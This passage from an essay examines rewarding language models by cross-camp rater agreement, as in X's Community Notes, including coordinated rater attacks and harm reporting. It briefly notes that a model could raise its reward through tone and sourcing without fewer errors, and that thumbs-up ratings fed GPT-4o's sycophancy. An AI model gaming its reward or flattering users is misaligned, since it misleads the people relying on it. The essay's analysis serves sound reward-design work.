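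Raters can give reasons for their ratings, which suggest what earned the approval. They credited AI notes with good sources and unbiased language more often than human notes. But critics called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (in 24.0 and 22.6 per cent of critical ratings). They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the model had tried to correct a joke. A model rewarded for agreement could therefore raise its score by improving its tone and sourcing, without making fewer mistakes.

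Written feedback may correct more than ratings do. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied notes that a language model drafts and then revises using volunteers' suggestions. The notes generally became more helpful with revision, and suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim helped most. But X published them less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a main obstacle. The suggestions changed the notes' text, not the model's parameters, so this isn't evidence about training.

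*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also calls its method reinforcement learning from community feedback, but its reward comes from citations rather than agreement between camps. Citations show how strongly a field responded to a paper, though a large camp that cites its own members can raise the count without persuading anyone else.

### What agreement corrects

On the gardening forum, bridging would help with the quarrel over lawns. Once the algorithm had learned who belongs to which camp, it would explain much of the neat camp's hostility toward the reply "Stop mowing until June" by their viewpoint, so the camp couldn't make the reply look worse by recruiting more members who share its view.

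This correction is imperfect. Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew each note's true helpfulness and bias. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those the algorithm published were unhelpful by the simulation's standard.

Bridging does not correct a prejudice that both camps share. If the neat and the wild camp both give replies with Latin names an average rating of 0.1, such replies score −0.1, which is below the −0.05 level at which X's formula counts a note as not helpful. Because the camps' ratings don't differ, the algorithm has nothing to discount and attributes their shared dislike to the reply itself. Bridging would change nothing in the invented group whose sanctions followed unusualness more than harm if both camps reacted that way.

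The insecticide reply shows the opposite error. Suppose the forum's 60 beekeepers are spread evenly across the two camps and all rate the reply 0, while the other 600 members give it an average of 0.7. The overall average is 0.64, so the reply's helpfulness score is about 0.44 and it passes. The beekeepers disagree with the other members, but this disagreement doesn't match the division between the two camps.

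X's algorithm uses a single scale of viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues explain that adding more scales could make it look for agreement across differences that don't matter, such as a taste for jokes. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, warns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) that using only one scale is risky in societies divided by religion, ethnicity, language and caste at once, because a harmful note could be published when the majority groups agree on it.

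Discounting viewpoint can also weaken a justified complaint, because bridging treats a dispute between people who do harm and people who object to it like any other dispute. In Muscat and Riyadh, players who gave 10 to 19 tokens punished free riders more than full contributors, while players who gave nothing did the reverse. If we treat these two groups as camps and give them equal weight, a free rider receives 1.39 tokens of punishment and a full contributor 1.16. The free rider is still punished more, but the difference of 0.23 is only about a fifth of the difference among the players who gave 10 to 19 tokens.

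### Faking or blocking agreement

Coordinated raters can attack a bridging algorithm by faking agreement. Selvam and colleagues calculated that fewer than ten well-chosen ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the 0.40 threshold. That estimate covers only the central formula, but X also looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

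Blocking a note seems to be easier than getting one published. Laprevotte estimates that one established account can suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targets, while five accounts together can get only 4.0 per cent of theirs published. Laprevotte proposes an additional rule that would publish a note if the evidence from its raters was at least as strong as the evidence for five earlier published notes. On past data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes, which randomly chosen raters liked about as much as the notes only X's system published. It would reduce successful suppression to 5.6 per cent but raise successful promotion to 17.7 per cent.

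Either attack would alter the reward of a model in training. Repeated suppression of its notes on one subject could teach the model to avoid that subject, even if all those notes were accurate.

### More raters

The simplest correction is to collect more ratings. Suppose individual ratings of a reply typically vary by 0.4 around their average. The random error in the average is then about

0.4 / √n

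where n is the number of raters. It is 0.08 with 25 raters and 0.008 with 2,500. But if everyone marks down Latin names by 0.5, both averages are 0.5 too low. The larger group only makes the engineer more confident in the wrong number.

Truong and colleagues came closest to testing how much additional ratings help. When 2,000 simulated people each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones unpublished. With a more realistic average of about 92 ratings per note, it left more than 40 per cent of them unpublished in every version the researchers tried. The two simulations also differed in how much the notes varied, so the number of ratings may not explain the whole gap. Because the researchers gave each note a true helpfulness that raters could perceive, the simulations don't show what happens when all raters are wrong in the same way.

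A larger pool dilutes a fixed number of dishonest raters. Ten coordinated accounts are a tenth of 100 raters but a hundredth of 1,000. This protection disappears if the attackers also recruit. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a published note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove the subscribers caused this, but researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

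Bad raters don't need to coordinate, either. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm published no helpful notes once about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down notes they recognised as helpful. X's algorithm filters out people whose ratings often conflict with the outcome, but by then the bad raters had changed the outcome, so the filter no longer caught them.

The way a note's raters are selected therefore matters, as well as their number. X now asks randomly chosen contributors for ratings and calculates a separate score from those ratings. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't publish the note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked one contributor in 100, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts. Random selection makes it hard for a group to target a particular note, but it can't remove a prejudice that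 most contributors share.

### Asking the people who bear the loss

The remaining correction is to measure harm separately, using reports from the people affected. The evidence for it is indirect, because none of these studies of Community Notes collected such reports. The best support comes from the Melbourne experiment with wasteful contributions. The experimenters knew what every player earned, so they could see that the groups were enforcing a custom that lost them money. If they had seen only the fines, refusing to contribute would have looked like the harmful act.

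The Oversight Board gives a further reason not to leave judgments of harm to raters. It doubts that Community Notes can do much about misinformation linked to harm, because few notes appear and many appear late. It also warns that poor internet access and fear of reprisals can keep people from taking part. If those people are also the ones a post endangers, their absence makes its ratings more favourable than they should be.

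On the forum, the engineer could ask beekeepers, including neighbours who aren't members, whether they had lost bees after nearby gardeners sprayed open flowers. If 45 of the 60 beekeepers report losses, that is 75 per cent of the people at risk but only 7 per cent of the forum's 660 members, so an average over all members would hide the harm again.

She also has to decide how the reports affect the reward. If she subtracts a harm score from the approval score, advice that kills bees can still earn a reward with enough approval. She could instead make harm a separate condition, so that advice that fails the harm check earns no reward, however much agreement it gets. X similarly rejects a note with a strong viewpoint, however high its general helpfulness. This wouldn't ensure that the model learned why the advice was wrong.

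A harm measure of this kind also works for chatbots, where bridging often can't. Users in private conversations usually rate replies that nobody else sees, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Developers can't measure agreement unless they show the same reply to other people or predict their reactions. But they can still ask what happened to a person the user's decision affected.

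But small groups of affected people are easy to imitate. If no bees had died, adding 15 false reports to 60 honest ones would make it look as if a fifth of beekeepers had lost bees. The insecticide seller could also organise other sellers to report that warnings about spraying had harmed them. Their lost sales might be real, so checking for lies wouldn't be enough. The engineer would have to decide whether a seller's lost income should count against advice that protects other people's bees.

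Physical evidence would make false reports harder. She could ask an independent inspector to examine a random sample of hives and compare places where gardeners followed the advice with places where they didn't. The inspector could also find losses that nobody had reported, since a neighbour whose bees have died may not know that anyone sprayed.
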